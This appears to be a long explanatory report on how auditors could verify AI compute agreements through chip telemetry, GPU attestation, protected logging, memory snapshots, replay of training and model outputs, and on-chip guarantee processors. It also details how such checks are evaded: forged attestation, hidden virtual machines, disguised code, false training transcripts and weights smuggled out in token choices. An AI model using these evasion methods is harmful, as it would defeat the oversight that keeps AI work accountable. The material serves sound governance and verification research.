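### Do coarser readings leak less?

Supporters of audits can reply that an auditor doesn't need live readings. Chips could report their readings rarely, after a delay, or only as a total across many chips. This should reduce what leaks, but the evidence suggests that modest reductions are not enough.

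The readings in *Energon* revealed the model's family even though they were already coarse. A GPU performs trillions of operations in the seventh of a second between readings. Zhang and colleagues suggest restricting who can read the NVLink counters.

*Rethinking Side-Channel Analysis* (2026) compared two defences against an attacker trying to work out which website someone was visiting. It studied ordinary software interfaces, not AI chips. Slowing the readings to a normal rate lowered the attacker's accuracy by nearly 6 percentage points, but it remained above 90 per cent. Adding random noise worked much better and cut accuracy to nearly 30 per cent, though guessing would have achieved only about 1 per cent. Noise also makes the readings less useful to programs that legitimately need them.

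An auditor's readings could be far coarser than any of these. If 29,000 chips each reported one 8-byte total per day for 100 days, the auditor would receive about 23 megabytes. A model with a trillion weights, stored at 2 bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, which is over 80,000 times as much. Genuine daily totals therefore could not contain more than a tiny fraction of the weights. A rival who saw them could still learn when a large training run began and how long it lasted. Delaying the reports would make that information less valuable, but the rival could still learn it.

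Noise could also do less harm in an audit than in other uses. If each chip's total had an independent random error of 10 per cent, most of the errors would cancel out, and the total for 29,000 similar chips would be off by only about 0.06 per cent. But the noise must be outside the control of the operator, who could otherwise make every chip report too little. The chip would also have to limit how often it reported, because anyone with enough readings of the same chip can average out the noise.

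This approach suits limits on total computation. It works less well for a rule that allows chips to answer requests but not to train models, because the auditor then has to recognise the type of work. Such an auditor would want evidence like the link traffic that let Zhang and colleagues tell 18 applications apart. Blurring that traffic enough to hide which model is running might also hide whether the chips are training a model.

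## How far can a chip be trusted to report on itself?

Counters detailed enough to identify a workload can also expose its secrets. Attestation, in which the chip signs a report on itself, may avoid this problem. If the report shows that the chip has loaded code the auditor has already inspected and approved, that code can examine the sensitive data and release only the result. NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs can already sign such reports. NVIDIA added the feature for customers who process private data on rented machines and, much like auditors, do not want to rely on the owner's word.

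### Attestation on an NVIDIA GPU, step by step

Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, traced most of this process on the H100. An auditor could follow the same steps as a customer:

1. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique secret key into the GPU. It also issues a certificate, a signed statement that the matching public key belongs to a genuine NVIDIA device.
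2. Each time the GPU starts, permanent code inside it loads the first piece of firmware and checks that piece's signature. The chip also measures its firmware and settings, which means recording a hash of each. It then derives a second key, the attestation key, and vouches for it with the burned-in key.
3. The auditor collects a chain of five certificates that leads from the attestation key back to NVIDIA. The auditor uses their own copy of NVIDIA's root certificate, in case the operator's software supplies a fake, and asks an NVIDIA server whether any certificate in the chain has been revoked.
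4. The auditor sends a new random number for the GPU to include in its reply, as proof that the report is fresh.
5. The GPU returns a report signed with the attestation key. It contains 64 measurements and identifies the firmware and driver.
6. The auditor downloads NVIDIA's signed list of reference values for those versions and compares them with the measurements. A single mismatch means that the GPU is not in an approved state.

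Secure Boot would not be enough on its own, because old firmware with a known flaw still carries a valid signature. Attestation lets the auditor see the version and reject it.

The GPU's confidential mode works only with a confidential virtual machine, a software-created computer whose memory an Intel or AMD CPU protects from the server's owner. The CPU has its own keys and signs its own report, so the auditor depends on the security of two chips, usually from different manufacturers.

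### What a valid report leaves open

| Question | Does a valid GPU report answer it? |
|---|---|
| Is this a genuine NVIDIA GPU, and which one? | Yes |
| Which firmware is it running? | Yes |
| Is confidential computing switched on? | Yes |
| Which model did it run, and on what data? | No |
| What did it do before or after signing the report? | No |
| Was the operator using other chips? | No |

A GPU training a banned model and a GPU simulating the weather can produce identical measurements, because both run the same NVIDIA firmware. An attestation report also describes only a single moment. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, attestation is typically a one-time event at start-up. That suits a customer who wants to check a machine before sending it secrets, but an auditor interested in a whole month would have to repeat the check. NVIDIA recommends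 regular attestation in its release notes (2025).

### From a report on the chip to a record of its work

The CPU's report can fill part of the gap, because it includes a hash of the software that the confidential virtual machine started with. If that software keeps a log, the auditor can learn what the GPU worked on. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, describes how companies could adapt existing private AI services in this way. (TEE, short for trusted execution environment, is the general name for hardware-protected environments.) A typical design would work like this:

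1. The auditor reviews the source code of the logging software and computes the hash of the finished program.
2. The operator starts that program in a confidential virtual machine, and the CPU measures it.
3. The program creates a session key in memory that the operator cannot read. The CPU includes the public half in its signed report, which ties the key to the approved program.
4. For each job, the program hashes the model and the data, notes how much computing time the job took, and signs the entry with the session key.
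5. The auditor, or an automatic check, reads the log and compares the models' hashes with a list of permitted models.

The log contains hashes and totals, so it reveals neither the weights nor users' messages. Much of the technology already exists. Apple, Google and WhatsApp have published designs for AI services that use protected environments to keep users' data private even from the company running the service. Baker and colleagues add that the UK AI Security Institute has run a pilot of confidential safety evaluations with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software.

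The log's reliability depends on what the CPU measures. If the CPU measures a program but not the settings file that specifies which model to load, the operator can change the file without changing the hash. Gloria Z thinks omissions like this are perhaps the most likely way for such a system to fail, and notes that the security firm Trail of Bits stressed them in its audit of WhatsApp's design.

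A careless hash can also fail to identify the model that runs. If it covers only the values of the weights and not their arrangement, two different models can have the same hash. For example, the numbers 1 to 6 can form a grid of two rows or three, and the two grids give different results in a calculation. The program could also hash the weights before a later step changes them. Separately, an attacker who takes over the virtual machine's operating system after launch can replace the approved program while the original measurement stays valid.

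The auditor also needs proof that the finished program came from the source code they reviewed. Ideally anyone could rebuild the program from that code and get exactly the same file, but Gloria Z notes that most software does not yet allow this. Such rebuilding may be especially difficult for AI companies, whose programs are complex and often secret.

### Code that disguises its purpose

A log like this works best when the operator runs a few approved programs, such as a standard server for answering requests. Developers who train models write new code constantly, and an auditor can't tell what unfamiliar code does from its hash.

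Baker and colleagues propose a more ambitious version, in which the chips help to check new code. This "on-chip layer" is one of their six largely independent ways to verify an agreement. It requires Secure Boot that an operator cannot secretly disable, so that every chip always runs system software the auditor trusts. When the operator loads a job, it declares whether the job is training or answering requests, and which parts of memory will hold the weights and the data. The system software checks the declaration against the code and what happens as the job runs, then signs a certificate.

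To stop the operator from hiding certificates, each chip could keep a tamper-proof count of how many it has issued. If the count is 500 and the operator hands over 497, the auditor knows three are missing. Alternatively, chips could slow down unless the auditor regularly confirms receipt of their certificates.

Checking the declaration is the unsolved part. An operator could declare that a cluster is answering requests while secretly using it to train a model, and could encode the new weights in output that looks like ordinary text. The system software therefore has to examine activity inside the cluster as well as what goes in and out. It could look for typical patterns, such as chips repeatedly combining their weight updates during training. Data that never takes part in these exchanges is probably not the weights.

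But an operator who knows which patterns the software looks for can write code to imitate them. Baker and colleagues list this among the open research problems, because even with trustworthy system software, nobody has a reliable way to verify code, models and data that the operator has deliberately obscured. An agreement could avoid the problem by permitting only approved programs, but that would severely restrict research on new training methods.

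### Work that leaves no record

An operator may not need to disguise forbidden work if it can run that work where no approved software monitors it. The operator controls the hypervisor, the software that divides a server into virtual machines, so it can start a second confidential virtual machine without the logging program. The first virtual machine cannot detect the second. The protection that keeps the operator out of a customer's work also keeps the logging program out of other work on the same server.

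Gloria Z estimates how long an operator would need to reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a threshold in MIRI's proposed treaty, by diverting 1 per cent of a data centre's capacity. If the data centre has 10,000 GPUs that each perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, the diverted share performs 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second and reaches the threshold after about 116 days, or 290 days at a more realistic utilisation of 40 per cent. Every report and log that the auditor receives during that time could be genuine.

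The operator could also restart a GPU with confidential computing off, use it for a week and then turn the mode back on. Baker and colleagues suggest several remedies. Chips could count the clock cycles they run without approved firmware, or the manufacturer could issue firmware that makes Secure Boot impossible to disable. Auditors could demand fast replies at random times, or compare the logs with electricity meters. The random checks would catch a GPU that runs for weeks with confidential computing off, but would often miss one that does so for an hour.

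### Multi-GPU support

Large models need many GPUs working together, and support for this in confidential mode has changed quickly. According to NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes, eight GPUs of the H100's generation could share one confidential virtual machine, but data passing directly between them was not encrypted. The newer Blackwell generation was limited to one GPU per virtual machine, which NVIDIA described as temporary. A white paper by Nertney and Mandakolathur, updated the same month, already described eight Blackwell GPUs with encrypted links.

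NVIDIA now lists that arrangement as supported on its HGX B200 and B300 systems. In its tests on a B300 running a Qwen language model with 397 billion parameters, confidential computing reduced tokens produced per second by 1 to 7.5 per cent, depending on the load. The loss was below 5 per cent in 10 of the 14 tests. Petrie and Aarne guess that operators would tolerate a 5 per cent loss if regulations demanded it.

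That test involved answering requests, but training across thousands of GPUs is harder to protect. With eight GPUs per virtual machine, the 29,000-chip run in the earlier example would need 3,625 virtual machines, and the auditor would have to check the reports from all of them and fit their logs together. As of August 2025, confidential mode also blocked network cards from accessing GPU memory directly, and large training runs rely on that direct access for speed. The evidence for attested logs is therefore much better for a single server answering requests than for a frontier training run.

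### Dependence on the manufacturer

NVIDIA issues the GPU's certificates, runs the service that lists revoked ones, signs the firmware and publishes the reference values. A successful check shows that the chip is in a state NVIDIA approves, and the auditor has to trust NVIDIA for the rest. Gloria Z points out that anyone who can certify new keys can produce valid reports for any software without having a chip.

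A US regulator could probably trust NVIDIA's certificates and firmware. A Chinese inspector checking an American data centre would have to believe that the US government had never pressed NVIDIA for a special certificate or a special version of the firmware. Baker and colleagues suggest withdrawing the manufacturer's signing keys and giving the auditor the power to approve firmware. The operator and auditor could also produce reference values together by simulating a correct start-up in an environment that both trust. Neither measure would reveal a weakness that the manufacturer had built into the chip.

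Outsiders would struggle to find such a weakness. Gu and colleagues found that the only open-source part of NVIDIA's system was a driver that runs on the CPU. They could not establish which of the GPU's internal processors produces the attestation report, because NVIDIA names different ones in its patents and in one of its presentations.

Gu and colleagues also tested the barrier meant to hide the GPU's control registers from the server's owner. They read about 4.2 million positions on an H100 in confidential mode, and 99.78 per cent returned zero. But 1,042 positions returned other values, and no public document explains what most of the registers do. Some messages between the CPU and GPU also had unencrypted headers that could let an observer guess the type of command. They reported their findings to NVIDIA. None of the findings would let an operator forge a report, but a suspicious state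 has little reason to trust a system this opaque.

### Forged reports

The makers of these protections expect the cloud company's locks and cameras to deal with anyone who tampers with the hardware, but in an audit the party under suspicion owns the building. Research systems often make the same assumption. *PAL*M* (2026), which attests to properties of large generative models using Intel CPUs and the H100, assumes that the GPU hardware is trustworthy and excludes attacks such as tapping the memory connections or swapping GPUs.

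*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes a physical attack using a device that sits between a server's CPU and its memory and records the data passing through. The device cost less than $1,000 in mostly second-hand parts, whereas earlier research had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. The CPU encrypts its memory, but the same data at the same address always looks the same when encrypted. The researchers used these repeats to recover the key that underlies Intel's attestation, on a fully updated machine with the highest trust rating. They could then sign reports for software that was not running in a protected environment.

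The attack also defeated checks on NVIDIA GPUs, although the researchers did not extract a GPU's key. They presented a genuine GPU report from a different computer as their own and ran their work on unprotected hardware. The CPU and GPU reports are separate, so once the CPU's report is false, the auditor cannot reliably tell which machine the GPU is in. An operator could use this method to show the auditor a flawless set of reports while the real work went unrecorded.

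Intel and AMD both replied that their products are not meant to resist attacks of this kind. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, reports that Intel cannot fix the memory encryption with an update, that AMD planned no new firmware, and that the attack takes about 15 minutes.

Some attacks don't require touching the hardware. AMD's server CPUs have a safeguard in case an attacker breaks an old firmware version. The chip hashes a root secret repeatedly and gives newer firmware a value from earlier in the sequence. In simplified form, version 20 receives the secret after 235 rounds of hashing and version 21 after 234. Version 21 can compute version 20's value with one more round, but the hash can't be reversed, so an attacker who breaks version 20 should not be able to forge a report from version 21.

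In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) extracted the root secret itself from AMD's Milan processors, the first generation with this safeguard. They needed only software and full control of the server, which an operator already has. Anyone with the root secret can compute the value for every version and forge a report from any of them. AMD published a security notice about the first stage of the attack. It replied that the second stage, which extracts the secret, needed no action because it depended on the first, which exploited a flaw AMD had already disclosed. Auditors could refuse reports from Milan processors, but they would have to know about the flaw before an operator used it.

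Chuang and colleagues recommend accepting reports only from particular CPUs known to be in secure places, or checking where the hardware is. An auditor could register every CPU's key in advance. An operator would then have to extract a separate key for each server it wanted to fake, because using the same key on many servers would reveal the fraud. Extracting keys for the 3,625 servers in the training example would take about 900 hours at 15 minutes each. A state could manage this easily, though more people would have to know about the fraud. Registration also doesn't secure the operator's own data centre, so the auditor would still need seals, cameras or tamper-resistant enclosures.

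Better hardware would help, but it would take years to reach every data centre. Baker and colleagues see little sign that the current or next generation of AI chips will be secure enough. They cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel and AMD's confidential-computing and related security technology. Flaws in the silicon can usually be fixed only by replacing the chip, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Baker and colleagues therefore also propose putting the checks in separate devices, which auditors could inspect and replace without touching the AI chips.

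## Can auditors check the contents of memory without reading all of it?

Attestation gives an auditor evidence about the software on a chip. The chip's memory holds evidence of the work itself, but a full copy would reveal the operator's model. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to avoid copying all of the memory, and several later designs build on it. The chip stores a hash of part of its memory at random moments, and the auditor later has a small selection of those moments checked.

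### From a snapshot to a result

A large model does not fit on one chip, so each chip in a training run holds a portion of the weights. These numbers change after every training step, and their values at any moment depend on all the code and data that the chips have used so far. This makes it hard to invent a false history for them. Shavit's procedure works roughly like this:

1. At random moments, the chip's firmware pauses the work and copies the chip's portion of the weights to the operator's storage.
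2. The firmware hashes the copy and keeps the hash on the chip, where the operator cannot change it.
3. For each model, the operator keeps a training transcript: the code and settings, the training data in order, and checkpoints, which are full copies of the weights saved at intervals. The auditor receives only hashes of these.
4. The auditor picks chips at random, inspects them for tampering and reads the stored hashes. The operator has to produce a transcript that explains each snapshot.
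5. The operator loads the snapshot and the relevant part of the transcript into a computer that both sides trust, which checks them against the hashes.
6. That computer starts from the last checkpoint before the snapshot, runs the declared code on the declared data, and compares the result with the snapshot.
7. If the two agree, it tests the transcript against the rules, for example by searching the training data for prohibited material.

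The computer replays only a short segment of the training run. A government that replayed every run in full would need as much computing power as all the developers combined (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023, *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*).

With the right kind of hash, the operator doesn't have to reveal a whole snapshot either. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes splitting data into chunks, hashing the chunks in parallel on the AI chip, and then hashing the list of those hashes. If a chip split 80 gigabytes of memory into 80,000 chunks, the operator could prove that any one chunk was genuine by revealing it along with the list, which would be about 2.6 megabytes. Choi and colleagues suggest arranging such hashes as a tree, so that the operator would need to reveal only 17 of them with the chunk.

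### How many snapshots are enough?

Suppose a chip spends a fraction f of its time on undeclared work. One snapshot at a random moment misses that work with probability 1 − f, and n independent snapshots all miss it with probability (1 − f)<sup>n</sup>. If f is 1 per cent, 300 snapshots give the auditor about a 95 per cent chance of detecting the work.

| Share of time spent on undeclared work | Snapshots needed for a 95 per cent chance |
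|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 29 |
| 1 per cent | 299 |
| 0.1 per cent | 2,995 |

The size of the site doesn't affect how many snapshots the auditor needs, as long as the auditor samples at random from all the chips and all the time they were running. In the earlier example, an operator diverted 1 per cent of a data centre with 10,000 GPUs and needed 290 days to reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations. About one snapshot a day from the whole site would probably expose the diversion.

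The same formula applies to other hashed records. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) uses it for traffic into and out of a data centre. If the operator has misreported 0.1 per cent of the records, 3,200 random challenges have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one of the false ones.

Shavit also calculated how many chips an auditor would have to inspect in person. In the example, an operator has 100,000 H100s, each saving a snapshot every ten days on average, and spreads a forbidden run of 1.27 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations over a year. The run would occupy about 4 per cent of the chips. After 30 days, each of those chips has a 95 per cent chance of having saved at least one snapshot, so a randomly chosen chip has about a 3.8 per cent chance of holding evidence. Sixty inspections a year would give the auditor a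 90 per cent chance of finding evidence. For a run the size of GPT-3's, which took 3.14 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, the auditor would need 24,300 inspections a year for the same chance.

Snapshots taken before a run crosses a legal limit are not evidence of a violation, because the operator could have stopped the run at that point. Shavit's figures therefore apply to runs that reach about twice the limit.

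### What the odds depend on

A snapshot can reveal undeclared work only if someone checks it. Suppose 1 per cent of the chips' work is undeclared and they save 300 snapshots. If the auditor has only 30 of them checked instead of all 300, the chance of detecting the undeclared work falls from 95 to 26 per cent.

The operator must also be unable to predict when snapshots will be taken. If the auditor triggered them by sending a message to the data centre, the operator could hold the message back and swap the weights first. Shavit therefore proposes that the chip's firmware choose the times.

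The firmware that takes the snapshots has to copy the memory accurately. Shavit expects that a determined operator can defeat a chip's protections, and relies on physical inspections to find the damage. But Shen and Qin's attack on AMD processors needed only software, and an attack like that on an AI chip would leave no physical damage. One alternative is to have a separate processor take the snapshots.

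Even trustworthy firmware needs the weights' location in memory, and an operator could give it the location of harmless data while storing a forbidden model elsewhere. Shavit suggests recording the compiled program along with the snapshot, so that the auditor can later work out where the program stored the weights. A chip running a climate simulation has no weights to record, and Shavit knew of no straightforward way to distinguish such work from AI training. Some chips would have to stay outside the scheme until someone found such a method.

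### The cost of taking and keeping snapshots

Each snapshot can pause a whole training run. If each chip in the 29,000-chip example saved a snapshot every ten days, the run would pause 2,900 times a day. The H100's 128 gigabytes per second counts both directions of its link to the server, so data can leave at only about 64 gigabytes per second. Copying a full 80 gigabytes therefore takes about 1.25 seconds. The pauses would add up to about an hour a day, or 4 per cent of the running time, which is at least twice what Petrie and Aarne think operators would tolerate in ordinary circumstances. Copying only the weights would be quicker. Pausing all the chips at once would waste far less time, but a central server would have to coordinate them, and the operator might intercept its signal.

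Over 100 days the same run would produce 290,000 snapshots. Their hashes would take up about 9 megabytes, but full copies of the memory would take up 23 petabytes. The operator has to store these copies and the transcripts for as long as the auditor can request them under the agreement. It can't discard a snapshot and recreate it later, because on ordinary hardware the recreated version would probably differ slightly and not match the hash.

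### Why honest recomputation gives different results

Computers round the result of nearly every calculation, so the order of additions can change the answer. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A GPU splits long sums across thousands of parallel units, and the order in which it combines them can depend on the chip model, the software and how many requests the server is handling. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a Qwen model, given the same prompt 1,000 times with deliberate randomness switched off, produced 80 different answers.

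The snapshot the operator reveals must still match its hash exactly, since it is a stored copy. But the recomputed weights may differ slightly from the snapshot. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes several ways to handle this. Developers can make every chip add numbers in the same order, or calculate with extra precision and log how they round certain values. Alternatively, the auditor can accept small differences.

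In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) took the first approach and trained a 1.6-billion-parameter language model on 48 H100s. Anyone can replay any of the 80,957 training steps on an NVIDIA GPU, an ordinary processor or an Apple computer and get the same result down to the last bit. They published a hash for every step but a checkpoint only for every hundredth, because exact replay can regenerate the states in between. That would greatly reduce an operator's storage costs.

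Training ran about five times slower than with well-optimised standard software, and hashing added about six seconds to each step. Donaghy and colleagues expect to remove nearly all of the hashing delay by computing the hashes on the GPU. But even a fivefold slowdown is far more than the 20 per cent slowdown that Petrie and Aarne thought operators might accept with high-level support.

Accepting small differences is much cheaper. Choi and colleagues measure the gap between the recomputed and reported weights relative to how far the weights moved during the segment:

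error = ‖Ŵ − W‖ ÷ ½(‖Ŵ − W₀‖ + ‖W − W₀‖)

Here W₀ is the starting checkpoint, W the reported result, Ŵ the recomputed one, and the double bars mean distance. If the weights moved a distance of 10 and the two results are 0.2 apart, the error is about 2 per cent. The auditor can set the limit by repeating honestly run segments and measuring how much the results vary. *OVIG* (2026) applies a similar tolerance to gradients, the adjustments that training makes to the weights, because exact replay is hard to combine with optimised training software.

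### Replaying a model's answers

Checking declared use of a finished model is easier than checking training. A language model gives every possible next token a score, and the server picks one partly at random. If the operator commits in advance to the seed, the number from which the server generates its random choices, an auditor can reproduce those choices. The auditor feeds the whole answer into the model at once and checks whether each token is the one the seed should have produced. This is typically three to five times faster than generating the answer.

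Karvonen and colleagues tested this on three open models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. More than 98 per cent of the tokens matched. When two tokens differed, the gap between their scores helped to distinguish rounding errors from cheating. The method could reliably detect within 300 tokens that an operator had replaced the declared model with a cheaper version whose weights were compressed to 4 bits. Subtler compression of the model's working data took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

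For the largest model, the basic test could reliably detect a slight increase in the randomness of answers when both sides used the same hardware and software, but not when the honest comparison data came from both A100 and H200 GPUs. The method also requires access to the weights, and Karvonen and colleagues did not test it with speculative decoding, a common technique in which a small model drafts text for a larger one.

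Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, measured how often honest replays differ, using 250 answers from each of four models:

| Model | Tokens that differed | Answers with at least one difference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.40% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.55% | 79.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.65% | 74.8% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 1.75% | 87.2% |

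Every honest operator will soon produce some differences, so an auditor can't treat each one as a violation. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues calibrate the test separately for each model and its software, then add up evidence over many answers. If conditions stay as they were during calibration, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1 per cent.

### Secrets hidden in the rounding errors

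Any tolerance for honest errors also gives a cheat some room to hide secretly trained weights in ordinary-looking answers by choosing particular tokens. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, studied this method as a way for hackers to steal a model. They estimate that replay would increase the time needed to steal a one-terabyte model from about a day to more than 200 days.

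Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues found that their test caught an attacker who did not know the seed after a median of 6 to 14 answers, depending on the model. An attacker who knew the seed could limit changes to tokens where two candidates were almost tied, which is where honest errors also tend to occur. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the test never caught this attacker within 250 answers, even at the highest rate tried, about 0.03 bits per token.

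The relevant case is the one where the operator knows the seed, because an operator under audit runs the server. At 0.03 bits per token, smuggling out a model with a trillion 2-byte weights would take more than 500 trillion tokens, while a 256-bit key would take fewer than 9,000. Replay is therefore much better at stopping a whole model from leaking than at stopping small secrets, and a compact update to an existing model would fall somewhere in between.

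### Training transcripts designed to pass

An operator can also try to write a false transcript that passes the check. The crudest way is to claim that a snapshot shows a new model's random weights before any training. Shavit proposes requiring every run to start from weights that a public random-number generator produces from a short seed, so that the auditor can check them. This also stops an operator from presenting one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last ended.

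A more skilful operator could cheat by inventing training data that leads to the weights in the snapshot. To prevent this, the operator could be required to commit to the data before training begins, when it can't yet know what the snapshots will contain. Choi and colleagues go further and calculate the random seed from a hash of the data. Changing a single bit of the data then changes both the starting weights and the order of the data, so the operator can't adjust the data without restarting training.

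This defence does not work for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at tasks, because the operator can't commit beforehand to data that doesn't exist until training is under way. This is a serious gap, since developers now routinely train language models this way. An auditor could perhaps replay the attempts in the same way as answers to users.

Choi and colleagues also found a test for false transcripts. Just after a model trains on a piece of text, it predicts that text unusually well, and the effect then fades. An auditor can test 1 per cent of the declared data on nearby checkpoints to see whether the model trained on that data at the stated time. The new tests use about 1.3 per cent as much compute as the training. In experiments on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, they exposed transcripts that joined two separate runs together or filled a gap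 with made-up checkpoints.

They could not detect undeclared data, because the auditor doesn't have that data to test. Replaying the affected segment did reveal it, even when the operator had added only 5 per cent from a different source. But a modest addition to a few segments could escape detection, and a handful of examples can be enough to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers.

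Exact replay would catch even one altered example, but only if the auditor replayed the step that used it. If one of the 80,957 steps in *OPEN-1B* were bad, replaying 300 at random would have a 0.4 per cent chance of finding it. Donaghy and colleagues want many volunteers to share the work of checking the steps. This is possible because all the data is public, so a company with a secret model could not do the same.

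Replay also cannot detect that an operator has disguised what the code does if the transcript is accurate. A training program disguised as a physics simulation will match its transcript when replayed. The auditor would still need a way to recognise disguised code, which is an unsolved problem.

### A cluster secured by both sides

The replay requires a computer that can hold the operator's secrets and still produce results the auditor can trust. Baker and colleagues describe how rival states could share a small cluster for this purpose. The auditor supplies, guards and runs the chips. The operator controls the space around them, so it can block cables and radio signals, supervise the auditor's staff, check people for storage devices as they leave and limit what information goes out. In Shavit's version, the cluster has no permanent storage and reports only whether the operator passed or failed.

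Each pass-or-fail result is one bit, so 1,000 tests could reveal at most 1,000 of the 16 trillion bits in a model with a trillion 2-byte weights. But even one bit could reveal a trade secret if the auditor tested for a particular training technique. Baker and colleagues note that an operator who knows the tests can predict some of what the auditor will learn and limit the rest. Shavit, however, sees an advantage in keeping tests secret, because a cheating operator can't prepare for them. The auditor could compromise by showing the operator each test only after the operator has handed over its hashes, but the operator would then know those tests in later audits.

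The time needed for a check depends largely on the length of each segment. A cluster of 290 similar chips, a hundredth the size of the one in the training example, would need about 100 hours to replay one hour of training. Replaying 300 one-hour segments would take it more than three years, whereas 300 one-minute segments would take three weeks. Saving a checkpoint every minute would use a huge amount of storage, so Choi and colleagues suggest that the operator rerun a chosen segment on its own chips and save checkpoints more often. The auditor would then choose a shorter piece of that segment to check.

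The cluster also needs hardware similar to the operator's, and Shavit suggests building a separate cluster for each type of AI chip. Developers of custom chips might have to give some of those chips to a rival.

Cryptographic proofs could one day replace the cluster. The operator would run the model and produce a mathematical proof that it had done so correctly, which the auditor could check without seeing the weights. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), checking such a proof for Llama-2-70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters, took 46 seconds on an ordinary processor, but running the model in the required form and creating the proof took almost 14 hours for a single use. The method divided the calculation into 163 pieces, and the proof covered only 5 of them. A random selection of 5 would include any one false piece about 3 per cent of the time.

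## Can a second processor inspect the chip in the auditor's place?

Shavit's checks happen after the work is done, on a cluster that both sides have to guard. A small trusted processor beside each AI chip could instead check the work as it happens. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne, Ammann and Dalrymple describe such a system, called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned their work. The system is flexible because its rules are software, which the parties to an agreement could update.

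The inspecting device, the Guarantee Processor, would have deep access to the AI chip. It would check the chip's work against a rule and release only a signed certificate of the result. A sealed case, the Secure Enclosure, would protect both from tampering. A Guarantee Processor can be much simpler than an AI chip, so its designer could publish the whole design for auditors to examine without revealing the AI chip's secrets.

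To check a limit on training compute, the Guarantee Processors would exchange signed receipts. Suppose three groups of chips contribute 2, 3 and 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to one model. The Guarantee Processors add the receipts to get 9 × 10<sup>25</sup>, then certify only that the model took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The auditor doesn't learn the exact total or how the operator divided the work.

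Receipts could also show that chips did no forbidden work, as long as they account for all the chips' time, including idle time. With attested logs, an operator can run work without the logging software. A Guarantee Processor would prevent this if the chip could not run without it.

### Where the Guarantee Processor could sit

Petrie and Aarne compare several positions, which differ in what the Guarantee Processor could see and how far an auditor could trust its readings.

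| Position | What it could see | How easy its readings are to fake | How soon it could exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the AI chip | Everything in the chip, including its memory | Hardest, because the signals stay inside the chip | Soonest as new firmware for existing cores; years for a new circuit |
| In the memory stack | Weights and working data | Hard, because it reads the memory directly | Needs new memory designs |
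| In the network card | Traffic between servers, and memory through a slower link | Hard for traffic, easier for memory | Perhaps 2 to 4 years |
| In the server's control module | Power use, and possibly memory | Easiest, because it is off the main data path | Probably the simplest to fit |

NVIDIA's GPUs already contain small cores that can access everything in the chip, so a firmware update could turn one into a Guarantee Processor. But NVIDIA would have to help write the firmware and sign it, and outsiders would struggle to confirm what the firmware did because the chip's design is secret.

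The memory stack would be a good place for a Guarantee Processor because every leading AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory, so one design could serve many kinds of chip. In 2025 these stacks had little or no programmable computing power. According to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026*, Samsung presented a plan at the Hot Chips conference in August 2026 to move logic into the bottom layer of the stack and eventually place memory directly on top of the processor. This could make room for a Guarantee Processor close to the data, if memory makers agreed to include one.

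Petrie and Aarne consider the network card the most promising part for outsiders to modify. Network cards can already encrypt traffic and read a GPU's memory, and a data-centre owner can replace them. Amazon, for example, fits its own cards in NVIDIA's 72-GPU racks.

Building the Guarantee Processor into new AI chips would be more secure but would take longer. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with the new hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in frontier AI development. This includes 1 to 4 years for manufacturers to change all the leading designs. It would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to become too weak to matter at the frontier, if the world's computing power kept growing at its past rate. If manufacturers began in December 2026, the changeover would finish between about August 2030 and November 2034.

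The older chips would still work, though. The training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in the earlier example needs only 29,000 H100s out of the millions in existence. A rule with a fixed threshold would therefore need another way to check old chips long after frontier developers had moved to newer ones.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) is more hopeful about add-on hardware. It suggests that, with a serious effort, auditors could check data centres within a few years by installing narrow-purpose devices there and building a separate data centre that both sides have verified.

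### The interlock

A Guarantee Processor that only monitors the AI chip from outside the data path might miss data or receive false readings. Petrie and Aarne therefore favour an interlock, a component that all data entering or leaving the AI chip passes through. The Guarantee Processor can read, encrypt or block that data, so the auditor doesn't need to trust the AI chip as much. The same interlock could also work with chips from several manufacturers.

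Seeing the traffic matters because a chip in a large training run may appear to be doing ordinary matrix multiplication. The data passing between chips shows which larger job they belong to. The interlocks would control that data as follows:

1. The operator declares which devices will send data to which others.
2. Each Guarantee Processor finds its recipients in the declaration and looks up their public keys, either in its own table or by asking an outside authority to approve the connections.
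3. It creates a random session key for its outgoing data and encrypts a copy of that key for each approved recipient.
4. The recipients decrypt the session key and use it to read the data. Any other device sees only encrypted traffic.

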